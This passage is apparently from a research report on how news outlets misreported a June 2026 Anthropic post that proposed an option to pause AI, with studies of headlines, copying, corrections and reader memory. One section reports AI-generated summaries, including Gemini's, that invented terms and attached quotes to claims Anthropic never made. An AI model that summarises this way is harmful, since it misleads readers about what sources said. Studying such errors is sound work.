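A study led by Luuk Lagerwerf of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam also found that negative words were the most important factor in clicks across four Dutch news titles. Smartocto, which reported the findings, sells headline-testing software and supplied the system for the study. But Roy Wassink, a data analyst at the titles' publisher, DPG Media, warned journalists not to seek out negativity for clicks. Too much negativity can make readers less likely to return, and when a negative headline didn't match an article's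 positive opening, many readers left early. A publisher that depends on subscriptions has good reason to avoid both.

Simple wording may matter more directly to the June headlines. Shulman and colleagues analysed 7,371 tests from The Washington Post and 22,664 from Upworthy. On both sites, simpler headlines, meaning those with more common words, a less formal style and easier sentences, got slightly more clicks. Character count made no difference at the Post, and on Upworthy longer headlines did better, as Robertson and colleagues had also found.

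An editor who wants simpler words than "coordinated, verifiable pause" can use "pause button" or "should be able to pause", which are accurate and as simple as "Anthropic calls for AI pause".

Journalists may be bad at judging what readers find difficult. When Shulman and colleagues asked 524 members of the public to choose from a list of headlines, people chose the simple versions more often than the complex ones. They also recognised phrases from the simple headlines more reliably a few minutes later. Professional writers, including journalists, showed neither pattern. An editor might therefore keep a condition that ordinary readers skip over, or not see why a colleague wants to simplify it.

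None of these studies compared a headline that keeps a condition with one that leaves it out. To find out whether misstating the June post drew more clicks, a newsroom would have to test "Anthropic calls for AI pause" against "Anthropic calls for option to pause AI" on the same readers.

### What reporters want from a story

Novelty matters even before an editor chooses a headline, because a reporter first has to find a story and persuade an editor that it is worth running. In 2026, it is hardly news that a company reports faster coding or plans to hold conversations about verification, but it would be extraordinary for a leading AI company to want the whole industry to stop. Even an honest reporter may therefore read an ambiguous passage in the more interesting way.

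Fortune's coverage suggests that the problem sometimes starts with the reporter's understanding of the source. Nolan, a technology reporter, wrote in the story's second sentence that Anthropic was urging an "industrywide pause", much as the headline did. An editor could have rewritten the sentence, but the simpler explanation is that the reporter understood the post this way and the headline followed the article. If so, a longer headline would not have fixed the mistake.

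Wheatley's article is closer to the post than its headline is. In the first sentence, Anthropic calls on the top labs "to consider slamming on the brakes". The article later quotes in full the sentence about the option and explains why verification would be hard. Whoever wrote the headline seems to have dropped "consider".

Conflict also makes a story easier to write. Wheatley asked two technology analysts for comment. Rob Enderle said a global pause would be "practically impossible" and called the post strategic marketing, while Holger Mueller wondered whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the status quo to catch up or keep its lead. Their doubts have much more force against a call for a pause than against research on verification, which few people would dismiss so strongly.

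Chan and O'Brien got the headline right and still gave readers a conflict, by contrasting Anthropic with its rival OpenAI. They reported that OpenAI had "argued for a different approach" in a document that said no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI innovation. OpenAI had published the document the day before Anthropic's post, so it can't have been a reply. The two positions also don't clearly contradict each other, since Anthropic wanted other labs and policymakers involved too, but the contrast didn't misstate what Anthropic had asked for.

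Reporters with access to a lab can be drawn towards its emphasis. In May, the Anthropic Institute gave Axios its new research agenda before anyone else, and Clark told the outlet that AI progress would probably speed up further. In his June interview with Axios, he called the signs of continuing AI progress "the big story here". Axios then ran a headline about AI building its successors, with no mention of a pause. In this case the headline fairly described most of the post, though a sceptic might say that Axios had let the company choose it.

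Reporters with this kind of access could lose it if they misrepresent a company, so they may report its words more carefully. They may also be slower to ask whether a conditional promise is worth anything. Reporters without access risk less by misrepresenting a company and have fewer chances to check a doubtful reading before publishing.

Expertise can also help, because a specialist is more likely to know that proposing an option to pause is different from proposing a pause. But specialists can still misread a lab's remarks, as PauseAI and the Internet Governance Project did. People who had spent three years arguing about the 2023 open letter may have been especially quick to mistake the remarks for another one.

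### Money from AI companies and philanthropists

Some news organisations now earn money from the companies they cover. The Associated Press agreed in 2023 to license part of its archive to OpenAI, and in 2025 OpenAI paid for Axios to expand into four more cities. Such deals could make an outlet gentler towards its partner or harder on the partner's rivals, even if nobody instructs the newsroom to change its coverage.

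The June headlines don't fit that suspicion. Both outlets had a deal with OpenAI, and neither exaggerated what OpenAI's closest rival had said. Two outlets are too few to rule out an effect, and an article about OpenAI itself would be a better test. A researcher could compare each outlet's coverage before and after its deal, using similar outlets without a deal to help separate the deal's effect from changes in the news about AI.

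Philanthropists pay for AI journalism too. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, supports reporters who cover AI at established newsrooms, and its donors include organisations worried about catastrophic risks. Critics can reasonably ask whether this funding leads to more alarming stories. But it also pays for reporters who have time to read a long post in full and who know what verification means. A grant could therefore lead a newsroom to publish more stories about AI risk and make fewer mistakes in them.

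### The editors' defence

Editors can answer that a headline has to leave details out and that the article supplies them. Upworthy defends its own headlines this way, arguing that "headlines are not articles" and that 90 characters can't hold every detail. It defines clickbait as a headline that promises something the story doesn't deliver, and considers it normal for people to have to read the story to learn the rest.

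Much of this defence is right. No headline could hold everything Anthropic wrote about triggers, verification and rivals, and a reader who wants the details should expect to click. *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, a study of training people to detect clickbait, describes headlines as needing to summarise a story and attract readers to it. But it also cites a figure that only 40% of news readers go beyond the headline, which weakens the defence because the rest don't see the conditions in the article.

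The defence also covers only what a headline leaves out. "Anthropic wants a way to pause AI" omits almost all the conditions, but nothing in the post contradicts it. "Anthropic calls for global pause" omits the same conditions and adds a request that the company didn't make, so a reader would need the post to correct the headline, not just to fill in the conditions.

Upworthy's definition of clickbait fits SiliconANGLE's June headline but not Fortune's, even though Fortune's story is less accurate. SiliconANGLE's headline says Anthropic called for a pause, but its article quotes the company asking for the option to pause, so the story doesn't quite deliver what the headline promised. Fortune's article repeats its headline's claim, so an editor who checked only whether the two matched would have approved it. To catch the mistake, the editor would have had to read Anthropic's post.

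### Did the June headlines chase clicks?

Editors could compete for clicks without misstating the post. The outlets that got it right were neither unusual nor protected from competition. The Business Times, The Irish Times and The Deep Dive all compete for readers online, and all three conveyed that Anthropic wanted a plan, a button or a mechanism. eWeek left the pause out of its headline and used the warning about AI building its successors instead.

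The Associated Press and Reuters make an even better comparison, because both news agencies value a reputation for accuracy and both had to work quickly. The AP reported that Anthropic wanted coordination to allow for a pause, while Reuters reported that the company urged labs to pause. The agencies' business models are too similar to explain the difference. Reuters apparently even had an accurate headline at first, then changed it.

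Clicks could still have played a part. Reuters may have changed its headline to attract more readers, and outlets that misstated the post may have got more traffic than those that didn't. Editors who wrote accurate headlines may also have wanted clicks, since "pause button" is a catchy phrase. But ordinary misunderstanding explains the pattern at least as well. Some editors and reporters saw the difference between having the option to pause and pausing, while others either missed it or thought it too small to matter.

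Like most news stories, Wheatley's article and the Associated Press story don't mention who chose their headlines or whether anyone tested them. The most useful evidence would be a newsroom's records from 4 and 5 June, showing which headlines its editors considered, the order in which they used them and how many clicks each received. Those records could show whether an accurate headline drew fewer clicks than a false one or whether nobody had written an accurate one to test.

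## How the claim changed as the story was copied

Agence France-Presse (AFP), a French news agency, had published its story about Anthropic's post by the evening of 4 June, New York time. At least fifteen outlets printed it, from Uganda to New Zealand. They all started from AFP's text, so differences between their versions usually come from editing.

### One story in fifteen outlets

AFP's story opened by saying Anthropic had "suggested" a global pause, but the headline on most copies, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, is stronger. Eight outlets used exactly those words: CNA in Singapore, Geo News in Pakistan, The Jakarta Post, Philstar in the Philippines, Channels Television in Nigeria, New Vision in Uganda, the Irish site TechCentral.ie and the English edition of Asharq Al-Awsat. Eight editors are very unlikely to have written the same headline independently, and Mycow,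 a site for French speakers learning English, lists it as the title of an AFP article. AFP therefore almost certainly wrote the headline and overstated its own story.

CNA, TheJournal.ie and The Straits Times all printed AFP's text, and two more of the eleven unconditional headlines in June came from Reuters. The text with Good Morning America's first video is so close to AFP's opening that it may have come from AFP too. The eleven headlines were therefore not all independent misreadings of the post, but counting identical headlines once understates how widely AFP's version spread.

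The biggest change was in AFP's own report, before other outlets copied it. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark supported having an option to pause, but AFP reported this as a suggestion to pause. An editor could notice the difference only by comparing AFP's opening with the quotation about the option two paragraphs later, or by reading the original post. AFP also dropped "if it were possible" when it reported that Anthropic thought a slowdown would likely be good, but it kept the requirement that companies in several countries stop together under rules that everyone can verify.

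Some editors softened AFP's headline. TRT World's *Anthropic suggests pause of global AI development, warning that 'human role narrowing'* uses "suggests", the milder verb from AFP's text, and News Times (2026), a Nigerian site, used the same headline. *Anthropic calls for pause in global AI development*, from Inquirer in the Philippines, differs from AFP's headline by one preposition. The Straits Times strengthened the headline with "freeze". Its story's web address contains AFP's headline word for word, so the newspaper's own editors probably made the change.

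AFP hadn't made clear who thought the latest models were showing signs that they could escape control, and Favaro and Clark never made that claim about present models. Geo News added a subheading in which the company warns that AI systems "increasingly show signs of escaping human control". Hürriyet Daily News put the claim in its headline, *AI models could escape human control, warns Anthropic*, left out the pause and tagged the story "Terminator". Readers of a story about a company easily assume that an unattributed claim comes from the company, and several editors seem to have done the same.

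The New Zealand radio station Newstalk ZB published a more heavily edited version. It says Anthropic "has called for" a pause, instead of suggesting one, and applies the pause to "building AI systems", not just the most powerful ones. It still says the companies have to stop together, but omits the words about rules everyone can verify and the quotation "We are not there yet". It also changes AFP's description of AI that improves itself "without much human help" to "without human help". Whoever made these changes may only have wanted a shorter story, but each one makes either the danger or the proposal sound bigger.

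TheJournal.ie went back to the source. Its version links to Anthropic's post and quotes the company's more cautious wording about people losing control.

AFP improved its text too. In the later version, which Philstar and TechCentral.ie carried, Clark tells the BBC's Newsnight that "you want the option" to take your foot off the gas. The headline stayed the same, even though the story now mentioned the option twice.

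Other sites rewrote the story. The aggregator Feedbagel has two items based on AFP's text, *Anthropic calls for global pause on advanced AI development* and *Anthropic urges global moratorium on advanced AI development over safety concerns*, which describe the same proposal as a pause and as a moratorium. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026), apparently also a rewrite of AFP, was closer to the post than AFP's story was. It opens with Anthropic suggesting that the world "should consider slowing or temporarily pausing" development.

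### Second-hand versions

Straits Times journalist Irene Tham links to the newspaper's AFP story in the first sentence of her 16 June column for the paper, *Is Anthropic hallucinating when it calls for an AI development break?* (Tham, 2026). She writes that Anthropic "called for a global pause", but two paragraphs later she describes this as a "call to consider the option of a pause". She keeps the points that rivals would race ahead if one lab stopped and that verification is needed. But she describes the labs verifying "each other's code", whereas Favaro and Clark wanted them to verify that the others had slowed or stopped.

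Tham also writes that Claude is driving "an eightfold increase in engineering productivity". The figure measures lines of code, and she leaves out the warning in Anthropic's post that it overstates productivity. She calls the post a 10,000-word report, which is nearly twice its length.

A day later, five researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published a longer commentary, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). It lists the post itself as its first reference and keeps more of the conditions than AFP did. The researchers describe the proposal as "a conditional, collective action" that depends on verification, and mention that Anthropic showed a vague willingness to take part. They say the post implies that the United States and China would both have to join, whereas AFP had attributed this point directly to Anthropic.

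The Fudan University researchers then argue as if the conditions weren't there. They see Anthropic's release of two new models on 9 June as inconsistent with its "public call to halt frontier R&D", but a conditional commitment doesn't rule out releasing models before the conditions are met. Nolan's Fortune article, which they list as a reference, made a similar charge. They also list Wheatley's SiliconANGLE story and repeat the doubts of the two analysts in it, using those reactions to a supposed call for a pause as evidence that the proposal was received with little enthusiasm.

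The researchers also write in their commentary that recursive self-improvement could arrive "within two years". Favaro and Clark give no date in their post, and their timeline marks that stage "20XX?". The researchers may have been thinking of a separate prediction that Clark made in May. According to Axios, he put the odds at over 60% that a model would handle all the training of its successor before 2029, which is about two and a half years after the post.

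One of their mistakes makes AI look *less* impressive. They write that a skilled researcher typically needs four to eight hours to achieve the 52-fold speed-up that Claude reached in a coding test. Anthropic says a person needs that long to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

The campaign group PauseAI had more reason than the Fudan researchers to want a call for a pause. Its newsletter quotes the sentence about the option and the requirements that several labs agree to stop and can verify that the others have done so, but omits the warning that a slowdown could backfire. It also says Anthropic expects AI to eclipse human abilities "in the very near future", but the post describes this as part of one possible future and gives no date.

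PauseAI also quotes Anthropic as writing that the improvement of AI models is "accelerating rapidly", but the word "rapidly" isn't in that sentence of Anthropic's post. Unless Anthropic has edited the post since, PauseAI added the word to the quotation.

Tham, the Fudan researchers and PauseAI all kept the idea that labs would have to stop together and check on one another. All three also mentioned or quoted the option somewhere, but left it out when they summarised the proposal in their own words, as AFP had done in its opening. This suggests that labs should put their most important qualification in a short sentence that reporters will want to quote.

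### Exaggeration in health news

Researchers have measured how claims change between source and news most thoroughly in health reporting, where they can compare a journal article with its press release and the news stories that follow. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the research papers behind them and 668 news stories.

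The researchers looked for advice to readers more direct than any in the paper, causal claims stronger than the paper's, and conclusions about people drawn from research on animals or cells. For example, if a paper reported that wine drinkers had more cancer, "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" was a stronger claim, and "drinking wine increases cancer risk" was stronger still.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it when the release did | News stories that contained it when the release didn't |
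|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claims about cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration was therefore already in the press releases, which universities write to attract coverage. Yet Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggeration increased coverage. Of the releases with exaggerated claims about cause, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Releases with a caveat about cause were no less likely to be covered, though few had one.

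This study can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because the press officer and the reporter might each have exaggerated a dramatic finding independently. Members of the same research group at Cardiff University therefore ran an experiment, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019). Nine British press offices sent them 312 press releases shortly before publication.

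The researchers randomly assigned each press release one of four kinds of suggested edit. The first matched the headline and main claims to the evidence, for instance by writing "may increase" when a study had found only a correlation. The second added a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. The third combined both changes, and the fourth only swapped in a harmless synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could refuse the suggestions. The researchers then found 2,257 resulting news items and coded them without knowing which kind of suggestion each release had received.

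When Adams and colleagues compared the groups as assigned, the effects were small. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of the news items when the researchers had tried to correct the release's claims and in 52% when they hadn't. Statements about cause and effect appeared in 15% and 10%, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. But the press offices had rejected 45 of the 111 such statements the researchers suggested, and many releases in the comparison groups were already cautious. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found that press releases had become more careful about cause since the earlier research.

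The differences were much larger when Adams and colleagues sorted the releases by what they contained. News headlines matched the evidence in 60% of cases when the release did too, and in 32% when it didn't. A statement about cause and effect appeared in 20% of news items if the release had one, and in none if it didn't. This comparison was not randomized, and press offices that accept a caveat may differ in other ways from those that refuse it. Cautious releases showed no sign of getting less coverage in either comparison.

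In the health research, reporters almost never added a caveat that a press release lacked, and they usually left it out even when the release had one. This is the most useful lesson for AI labs, and the copies of AFP's story fit the pattern. TheJournal.ie added material from the post, but many outlets printed AFP's headline and opening unchanged. The health research also gives labs some reason to think they can state a condition prominently without losing coverage, which is less of a risk for a company as famous as Anthropic than for a university press office.

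Eleven of the nineteen headlines about the June story, or 58%, exaggerated what Favaro and Clark had asked for. In Sumner and colleagues' study of health news, only 10% to 18% of stories exaggerated when the press release hadn't. The comparison is rough, because the nineteen headlines came from a web search about a single event and several shared a source. But it suggests that the health findings, which traced most exaggeration to press releases, can't simply be applied to lab posts.

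A university press release also gives reporters a headline and a short summary to adapt. Anthropic's post was thousands of words long, and neither its title nor its introduction mentioned a pause, so reporters had to write their own summary. Leaving a caveat out of a health story usually changes how strong the evidence seems, whereas leaving out "the option" changes what Anthropic is reported to have asked for.

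### Versions written by AI

AI wrote some of the June copies. PulseAugur's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI development slowdown* carries a summary labelled as the work of Google's Gemini. The summary's only source is a post on the social network Mastodon with little more than a Wall Street Journal headline about a "global slowdown" and a link. According to the summary, Anthropic wants a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Dario Amodei said it should last at least six months.

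These are the terms of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter. Gemini apparently took details from the best-known call for a pause and added them to a headline that gave none. The terms made no sense as a proposal by 2026, because the leading labs had long since built models more powerful than GPT-4.

*THE TICKING TIME BOMB* (Ritenis, 2026), published by a small Australian site called The Sydney Times, claims that Anthropic "Demands Immediate Global Emergency Freeze". The site names Ritenis as the publisher and says that Gemini generated the article and the newsroom checked it. Several phrases closely match AFP's text. The article quotes Anthropic's sentence about having the option to pause but cuts off the reason, which is to let society and research keep up. It later quotes that reason accurately but attaches it to a claim Anthropic never made, that a freeze is "the only way" to achieve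 this.

Two bad examples don't show how often AI summaries drop a condition or credit a statement to the wrong person. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined a related question, how many expressions of uncertainty remain when AI shortens transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos about health. The summaries lost many of the conversational expressions, roughly equivalent to "I guess" in English. Formal ones, closer to "may", became somewhat more common, but not enough to make up for the loss.

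If the same is true of English summaries of AI news, Clark's spoken remark that "surely at some point in the future we might want that option" is more likely to lose its hedging than the more formal "we expect that we would" in the post. But counting hedges can't show whether they are still attached to the right claim. The Sydney Times article keeps the "may" when it has Anthropic telling the world to stop right now, "or we may completely lose control", but Anthropic hadn't made that demand.

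## What readers take from a headline, and whether corrections work

Some people who came across "Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development" in June 2026 scrolled past and saw only the headline. Those who read the article could often find out what Anthropic had actually written, but experiments suggest that a misleading headline affects what people remember even when the article is accurate.

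### People who read the article

Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, tested headlines that were misleading without being plainly false. Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* describes their first experiment, in which 51 students at the University of Western Australia read invented news articles about burglaries or deaths from natural disasters. In each article, the rate had risen slightly in the short term but fallen by much more over the long term. Half the students saw a headline that gave the long-term trend, such as "Downward Trend in Burglary Rate". The other half saw one that gave only the recent rise, such as "Number of Burglaries Going Up". In a quiz afterwards, students who saw the long-term headline averaged 58% and those who saw the misleading one averaged 46%.

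The misleading headline seems to have affected what these students remembered more than what they concluded. StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014) quotes a New Yorker article reporting that they remembered details that fit the headline more easily, but still drew sound inferences. The mismatch was obvious enough for them to notice and allow for.

Opinion pieces produced the opposite pattern. Big Think describes one in which more than a dozen science academies vouched for the safety of genetically modified food and a fictional campaigner disagreed. Some students read it under the headline "GM Foods may Pose Long-term Health Risks" and others under "GM foods are Safe". Pacific Standard reports that the headline did not affect what they remembered, but Big Think says it influenced what they thought about the food. Headlines on a piece about fluoride in drinking water also swayed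 readers.

In the second experiment, 47 students read invented crime stories, each with a photo of one person involved. Sometimes the headline was about someone else. According to 5election's *How Headlines Change the Way We Think?* (2015), students rated a victim's face more negatively when the headline was about the criminal, even though the caption and the article made clear who was in the photo.

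Ecker and colleagues offer two explanations. A headline steers readers towards one interpretation of what follows, and readers then struggle to update their memory when the article contradicts their first impression. 5election adds that subtle misinformation seems to do more damage than blatant misinformation, because people correct for misinformation when they notice it.

Readers can easily miss the difference between a pause and an option to pause. Someone who read Wheatley's SiliconANGLE story saw "pause" in the headline and again in the quotation about the option, and could have taken the quotation as confirmation of the headline. But the 12-point gap in quiz scores can't be applied directly to the June stories, because the burglary headline was true of a minor detail, while the June headlines were false about Anthropic's main request. The samples were also small, and all the students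 came from one university.

Later research supports part of the result. *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning*, by Carcioppolo and colleagues, compared accurate headlines with exaggerated ones and with questions, such as whether green tea extract causes liver damage. According to the summary in *Framing the News* (Smoak, Barideaux and Christ, 2026), people who saw the accurate headline recognised and understood more of the article, and reading the correct information there didn't fully undo the effect of a misleading headline.

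Smoak and colleagues tested whether a headline affects comprehension when only its *tone* clashes with the article. They paired positive and negative headlines about censorship with positive and negative articles, then asked readers five comprehension questions. Among 143 students at one university, those who saw a positive headline understood the article better when its tone was negative, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The effect did not appear in a second sample of 191 students. The test was weak because most of the first group hadn't perceived the headline's tone as the researchers intended. It gives little reason to think that a negative headline on a positive article leaves readers misinformed if the facts agree.

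### People who see only the headline

*Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (Sundar, Snyder and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 35 million links shared publicly on Facebook between 2017 and 2020. About 75% of shares came from people who hadn't clicked on the link. The proportion was higher for political content, especially extreme content, and for content that matched the user's own politics.

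Dolan (2024) describes the study well, but the article's headline, *Study finds 75% of Facebook shares are made without reading the content*, overstates the finding. Sundar and colleagues measured whether users clicked the links they shared, not whether they read the content. Facebook's *Private environment data tables*, the company's guide to the data, defines a share without a click as one by a user who "did not actually click on the link themselves". Someone who read the story in a newspaper's app and then shared a friend's post about it would count as not having clicked. Dolan mentions a similar limit, that some people may have been resharing something they already knew. The measure also can't show whether people who clicked read beyond the first paragraph.

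Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner (2021), in *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019*, used an earlier version of the same data and got a much lower figure of about 42% of shares without a click for the average American link. The difference may come partly from how they counted shares. They treated "shares" and "shares without clicks" as two separate groups, but in Facebook's guide, "shares" includes everyone who shared the link. If 100 people share a link and 73 of them haven't clicked on it, adding the 73 to the 100 gives 73 out of 173, or 42%. If Bailey and colleagues did this, their result nearly matches that of Sundar and colleagues.

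The two studies also disagree about false stories. Dolan reports that people were more likely to share false stories than true ones without clicking. Bailey and colleagues found that the rate of sharing without clicking was about the same for links that fact-checkers had rated false or partly false (40%) as for all links. After publishing, they learned that Facebook had left out the half of its American users for whom it had no estimate of political leaning, so their percentages don't describe American users as a whole.

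They also found that people clicked on only about 6% of the links that appeared in their feeds. This figure is more relevant to ordinary readers, most of whom never share a story. Many people who didn't click probably scrolled past without taking in the headline, so the other 94% can't all be counted as cases of someone reading only the headline. But a headline on Facebook can reach many more people than the article does.

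### Seeing the same headline again

At least eight outlets printed AFP's headline about Anthropic word for word, and others used similar wording, so some people will have seen the claim more than once. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* describes two experiments on the effects of repetition. Some participants rated how interesting a set of headlines was, while others rated how truthful it was. Later, everyone judged the accuracy of those headlines mixed with new ones. People who had first rated interest judged the familiar headlines more accurate than the new ones, but people who had first rated truthfulness did not.

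Most people probably scroll through the news looking for something interesting, so the first group better reflects how people ordinarily read it. *Illusory implications* similarly concludes that people can come to believe false statements after encountering them only incidentally.

PsyPost's *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* describes research in which sensational opening words made people less likely to believe a headline at first. When the researchers asked again 54 days later, belief in those headlines had risen. The same thing happened with health headlines after two weeks. If this holds for AI news, a reader who doubted in early June that Anthropic wanted a "global freeze" might have found the claim more believable by the end of July.

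### An illustration

A hypothetical reader sees the headline "Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development," doesn't open the story and hears nothing more about it. The table compares what she might reasonably conclude with what Anthropic wrote.

| What the reader concludes | Is she right? | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic worries that AI is advancing too fast for society | Yes | Society and alignment research may need time to keep up |
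| One lab stopping alone wouldn't be enough | Yes | Stopping alone "accomplishes much less" |
| The stop would be temporary | Yes | The option is to "slow or temporarily pause" |
| Anthropic wants labs to stop now | No | It wants the option to slow or pause |
| Anthropic is ready to stop its own training | Only under conditions | It expects it would slow or pause if others verifiably did |
| Labs could start a pause as soon as they agreed to one | No | Somebody first has to build the systems for checking |

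The reader has a roughly correct idea of Anthropic's concern but is wrong about what it asked for. This mistake matters most when she hears what the company does next. If she learns the following week that Anthropic has released a new model, she will probably think the company is hypocritical, and she won't know to ask whether anyone is working on verification, which would be more useful. She also doesn't know that Anthropic thinks a badly designed slowdown could make everyone less safe.

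If the headline used "freeze" instead of "pause", she might lose the third correct answer too. If she read Chan and O'Brien's headline, in which Anthropic urges coordination "to allow for a 'pause'", she would probably get the fourth and sixth rows right without opening the story.

Real readers may do better or worse than this one, since some would assume the conditions and others would remember only "Anthropic" and "pause". A researcher could test this by showing randomly chosen groups different June headlines and asking each whether Anthropic wants labs to stop training now.

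### Do corrections work?

Corrections reduce the influence of a false claim but don't eliminate it. Psychologists call the remaining influence the continued-influence effect. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the usual test. Participants read 10 to 15 short statements about an unfolding event, such as a warehouse fire. An early statement suggests a cause, and a later one withdraws it. Researchers then ask questions that don't directly mention the withdrawn cause, to see whether participants still use it to explain the event. Many do, even when they remember the correction.

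*The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports* (2015) points out that news is especially prone to this, because reporters publish an unfolding story piece by piece and some early pieces turn out to be wrong. Stating a false claim outright, as the headline "Anthropic calls for global pause" does, may mislead readers more than implying it. *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation* found that people relied more on explicit misinformation than on implied misinformation, with or without a warning or correction.

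These experiments mostly concern the cause of an event, and a correction such as "The fire wasn't caused by carelessness" leaves people wondering what did cause it. People may find it easier to replace a mistaken idea of a company's position, because a correction such as "Anthropic wants an option to pause" gives them a new one.

Readers may remember a correction better when it repeats the false headline, although editors might worry that repetition will make the falsehood stick. *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* describes a study in which people read true and false headlines without knowing which were which, and later saw true ones that corrected the false ones. Some corrections came with a reminder of the false headline and labels showing which was true. These reminders helped people recall the true details and remember that there had been a correction.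 A second study added the labels to the comparison group too, and people still recalled the true information best with the reminders.

A good correction of a June headline might therefore read: "An earlier headline said that Anthropic had called for a global pause in AI development. That was wrong. Anthropic called for a way to make a pause possible." The last sentence alone would be accurate, but it would give readers less help connecting it to what they had read before.

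*Combatting rumors around the French election* tested whether people remember a fact-check better when its headline asks a question or when it denies the rumour. The choice made no difference to how well the 217 participants remembered the main idea or the details.

All of this assumes that people see the correction. Researchers show it to participants in experiments, but outside an experiment, someone who scrolled past the original headline has little reason to come back to the story.

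### Did any outlet correct its June headline?

None of the eleven headlines that had Anthropic asking for an unconditional pause or freeze is known to have been corrected. The Straits Times updated its story at 11:12 a.m. on 5 June, less than four hours after publishing it, but kept "freeze" in the headline. TheJournal.ie lists the same time for its story's publication and last change, which suggests that nobody revised it afterwards. A later copy of Wheatley's story has the original headline. Only two outlets, Reuters and the BBC, appear to have changed a headline on the story, and both replaced an accurate version with a less accurate one.

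This record is incomplete because an outlet can edit a headline without announcing it, and a saved copy of a page shows only how it looked when it was saved. The editors may also have seen nothing to correct. "Calls for a pause" can be reasonably defended, as the comparison with a ceasefire shows, and a newspaper is more likely to correct a wrong name or number than a disputed reading of a sentence.

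The main public correction came from a campaign group, ControlAI, rather than a newsroom. It published *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* five days after Anthropic's post. The title repeats the false claim and denies it, which is the kind of reminder that helped readers in the experiments. But the people most likely to read the article already follow AI policy, and they may have needed the correction least.

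A week later, the headline of Tham's column in The Straits Times still described Anthropic as calling for "an AI development break". The column linked to the newspaper's "freeze" story without pointing out any problem with it. A journalist was thus repeating the claim twelve days after the post, when the original text and at least one rebuttal were freely available. One column can't show what most readers believed.

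### Changing the headline

Changing a headline helps people who haven't seen it yet, but not those who have already scrolled past it, unless the outlet also publishes a notice. It also doesn't correct copies of the story at other outlets. Speed matters too. Bailey and colleagues found that the average Facebook link spread fastest within a month of first appearing, and a headline about a company's blog post is probably old news well before then.

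An editor also has to change the right copy of the headline. According to Facebook's guide, the title in its data comes, where possible, from a field in the page's code that readers don't normally see. The Straits Times also had "freeze" in this field, so changing only the headline at the top of the article could have left "freeze" on the links that people shared.

In *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, Clelland and Haigh tested how small changes in a headline's wording affect readers. They took 18 real headlines, such as "Stroke Patients Recover Arm Use With Virtual Reality", and wrote two new versions of each, one with "some" before the group of people ("Some Stroke Patients") and one in the past tense. They then showed a mixture of the versions to 101 adults. People thought the treatment would work for 54% of patients on average after reading the original headline,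 and for 50% after reading the version with "some". The past tense made no significant difference. They conclude that writers have to be explicit if they want readers to notice a limit on a claim.

Milder verbs would therefore probably do little to fix the June headlines. "Anthropic suggests pause of global AI development", which some outlets used, may leave much the same impression as a headline with "calls for". Adding "plan" or "option" should work better because it changes what Anthropic is asking for, though Clelland and Haigh didn't test such a change.

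*When News Headlines Go Wrong*, a University of Maryland thesis, reports interviews with 12 journalists and 12 readers about misleading headlines. The journalists stressed that readers need media literacy, while the readers expected to be able to trust a headline as written. To fix misleading headlines, both groups added signs of uncertainty, restored missing context and removed emotional language.

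The right correction depends on what is false about the headline. Only restoring context would have fixed the plainest June headlines, such as "Anthropic calls for AI pause". That headline has no emotional language to remove, and adding uncertainty would give "Anthropic may call for AI pause", which is wrong in a different way.

### Clearer articles and summaries

Sundar and colleagues suggest that social media companies remind people to open a story before sharing it, and Bailey and colleagues mention that Twitter had begun asking people to click on a link before retweeting it. But a reminder helps only if the article is more accurate than its headline. Fortune's story repeated its headline's mistake, so someone who clicked on it would have come away more certain that Anthropic wanted a pause.

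Getting the first sentence right is more efficient than correcting it later, because it is the part readers are most likely to reach and other outlets are most likely to copy. Quartz did this, and so did the Associated Press story by Chan and O'Brien, which opens with Anthropic proposing that companies "come up with a coordinated way to pause" development. The internet portal Netscape ran the AP story with its headline and opening unchanged, so its visitors got an accurate version without anyone at Netscape having to check Anthropic's post.

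A lab can help by putting an equally plain sentence at the top of its own text. The trial with health press releases suggests this would improve some news stories, though only slightly on average. The trial measured what outlets printed rather than what readers believed.

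## What news coverage of AI risk contains

Most news about AI has nothing to do with pausing it, so the headlines about Anthropic's June post are a poor guide to the rest of the coverage. Researchers study AI coverage with content analysis, coding many news items by fixed rules and counting what they contain. They have found that the coverage is positive more often than negative, and that its warnings are mostly about jobs, fraud and misuse, with a small share about loss of control and extinction.

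### How much of the coverage is about risk

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, searched GDELT, a database of online news, for English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Removing press-release sites and articles they couldn't download left 31,252 articles from 115 websites. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify articles that described an effect of an AI system on people or society, and to summarise each harmful effect. This identified at least one harmful effect in 12,385 articles, or about 40%.

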